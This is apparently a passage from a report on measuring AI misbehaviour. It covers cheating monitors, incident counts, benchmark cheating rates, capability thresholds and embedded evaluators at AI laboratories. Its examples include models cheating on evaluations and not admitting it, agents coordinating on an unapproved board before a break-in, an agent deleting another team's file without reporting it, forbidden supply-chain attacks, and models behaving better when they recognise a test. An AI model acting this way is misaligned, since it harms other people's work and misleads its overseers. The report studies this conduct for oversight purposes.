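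A laboratory knows how many tasks its agents carried out and which cases it published, but it has to estimate what share of misbehaviour it detects. One way is to test its monitor on known examples. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes a language model that reads the record of each test run and looks for cheating. AISI checked this monitor against examples that people had found by hand. If such a monitor caught 40 of 50 known cases, the laboratory could estimate that it detects about 80 percent of similar ones. It would still know little about unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, which is why AISI treats its own rates as lower bounds.

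Asking the models whether they cheated is not a reliable check. In AISI's tests, they did not consistently admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time.

Laboratories also have to agree on what counts as one case. By Faisal's account, about 1,200 OpenAI agents took part in the events that led to the break-in at Hugging Face, and they exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board. That could count as one case or 1,200. The number of tasks is just as uncertain, because one agent may work for a minute and another for a week. Two laboratories could therefore rank in one order by cases per task and in the opposite order by cases per hour of work.

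The same set of runs can also give very different cheating rates, depending on whether the rate is a share of all runs or only of successful ones. In the hacking experiment that Kouremetis describes, models under ordinary instructions passed 41.5 percent of the tasks on average, but only 26.1 percent without cheating. The difference is 15.4 percent of all runs, or 37.1 percent of the runs that passed. Kouremetis also cites two earlier audits, one that found cheating in 0.3 percent of logs and another that found it in 3.4 percent of successful runs. Only the second figure is a share of successful runs, as the 37.1 percent is.

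A report's total depends on its rule for which cases to publish. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* counts 3,607 reports that users posted on public websites about misbehaving agents. A language model sorts the reports, and the project publishes only those the model classifies with at least 90 percent confidence. The model rated 121 of them as severe and 1,468 as having done no real damage, so publishing only the severe ones would shrink the total by a factor of about 30. Nobody has verified the reports, and the project has no figure for how many tasks went well. Its total can't show that thousands of cases are missing from OpenAI's own list.

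### Progress that a company expects

Other reports concern thresholds for which there may be no agreed test. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI progress, which applies whether the company has observed the speed-up or only expects it. On 10 November 2026, in an amended S-1, the document a company files before it sells shares to the public, Anthropic said it had met this threshold. It based the decision on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models.

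Declaring early that a threshold has been met is sensible for safety, because it lets a laboratory prepare before the danger arrives, but it makes reports harder to compare. Suppose two laboratories each have a threshold at twice the old pace of progress. The first measures 1.7 times the old pace, expects 2.2 within six months, and reports that it has met the threshold. The second measures 1.9, counts only what it has observed, and reports that it has not. A reader who saw only the two announcements would think the first laboratory was moving faster.

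Experts can also disagree about what has already happened. In a November 2026 review of Anthropic's August risk report, METR said the company had understated the acceleration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR adds that much of the evidence it could not publish had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain how to combine it.

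No reference unit would settle a disagreement like that. Laboratories could still make their announcements easier to compare by reporting the measured pace, the forecast and the date of the forecast separately. In the example, a reader would see 1.7 and 1.9 and could ask why only the first laboratory expected a further rise.

### The same test for every model

One outside body can remove many of these differences by running the same test on every model. Gray Swan launched its tracker on 1 December 2026 with 17 benchmarks. Its researchers write the tests, keep the questions private so that developers can't train on them, and publish every result. According to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, the company hopes to help developers agree on common safety standards.

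One benchmark measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Each model goes through 25 scenarios, with five repetitions of each variant. In one scenario, an agent has to free up space in storage that several teams share. One agent deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it. For each model, Gray Swan averages the share of runs with cheating over the 25 scenarios:

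| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The gap between Gemini 3.8 Flash and the models at the top is far too large to be chance. Chance could explain some of the gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2, because Faisal gives a range of 1.2 to 7.8 percent for Opus 5.5, which has the same score as Fable 5.2.

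The average also leaves out how the cheating is distributed across scenarios. A model would score 0.8 percent if it cheated in a fifth of its runs in one scenario and never in the other 24, or if it cheated in 0.8 percent of its runs in every scenario. A customer whose work resembled that one scenario would care a great deal which was true. Gray Swan also publishes results for each test environment, which can help distinguish the two cases.

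At a cheating rate of 0.8 percent, GPT-6.2 Astra would cheat on 8,000 of the next million tasks that customers give it, but the true number could differ. It could be much lower if most work offers fewer opportunities to cheat than the scenarios do, or higher if customers' tasks are longer or the model behaves better when it recognises a test. A very unhelpful model could get a perfect score by giving up on every task, so buyers should read the cheating rate alongside the rate of honest success.

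Results from other testers are not directly comparable with Gray Swan's. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives AISI's cheating rates over 475 hacking runs for each model: 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4, 11.4 for GPT-5.5, 12.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 9.1 for Claude Opus 4.7. These models are older than the leaders in Gray Swan's results, the tasks are different, and AISI counts attempts to cheat whether or not they succeed. With 475 runs per model, the differences between the three OpenAI models could also be due to chance.

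A good result on one kind of misbehaviour may not carry over to another. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that this model, an earlier version of GPT-6.2 Astra, carried out forbidden attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. A supply-chain attack reaches its target through software or services that the target relies on. The institute had switched off the classifiers that would normally block such activity. In Gray Swan's own tracker, the order of the models changes when they are tested on resistance to hidden instructions, and Google's newest Gemini models are among the strongest on that test.

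Gray Swan's independence also has limits. It pays for the public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but it sells private tests to AI developers. Because the questions are secret, outsiders have to trust the company's judgement about what counts as cheating.

### Evaluators inside the laboratories

An outside tester can run a finished model, but can't count a laboratory's incidents or see how fast its research is moving. For that, someone independent needs access to its records. Both companies now have such people, on different terms. Anthropic set out its terms in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) and OpenAI in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026):

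| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Six METR staff; others with less access | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Access | Similar to an employee's, for the METR staff | Within a scope agreed with each organization |
| Publication | Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports; other evaluators have more limited rights to publish | Each organization publishes independently |
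| What the company may hold back | It can require narrow redactions | It can redact confidential information and ask for delays |

When METR assessed Anthropic, the terms let Anthropic redact any information that was not already public. METR could share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative for them, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose the redactions and say whether its findings depended on the missing material. Readers know how much they are taking on trust, but they can't check the reasoning or repeat it with another laboratory's data.

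In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it plans to have evaluators from several organizations report incidents and monitor its main internal measurements. These include how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents, and how it divides its computing power. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, goes further by calling for legislation on frontier AI to include embedded evaluators.

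METR works inside both companies, so it is well placed to apply one definition of an incident to both and count the tasks behind each total. It could also test both monitors on the same known cases, much as each country measured an explosion at the other's site in the joint nuclear tests of 1988. OpenAI would have to include this work in METR's agreed scope, and both companies would have to let METR publish the same figures for the same months. If either company redacted its number of tasks, readers could compare only the incident counts.
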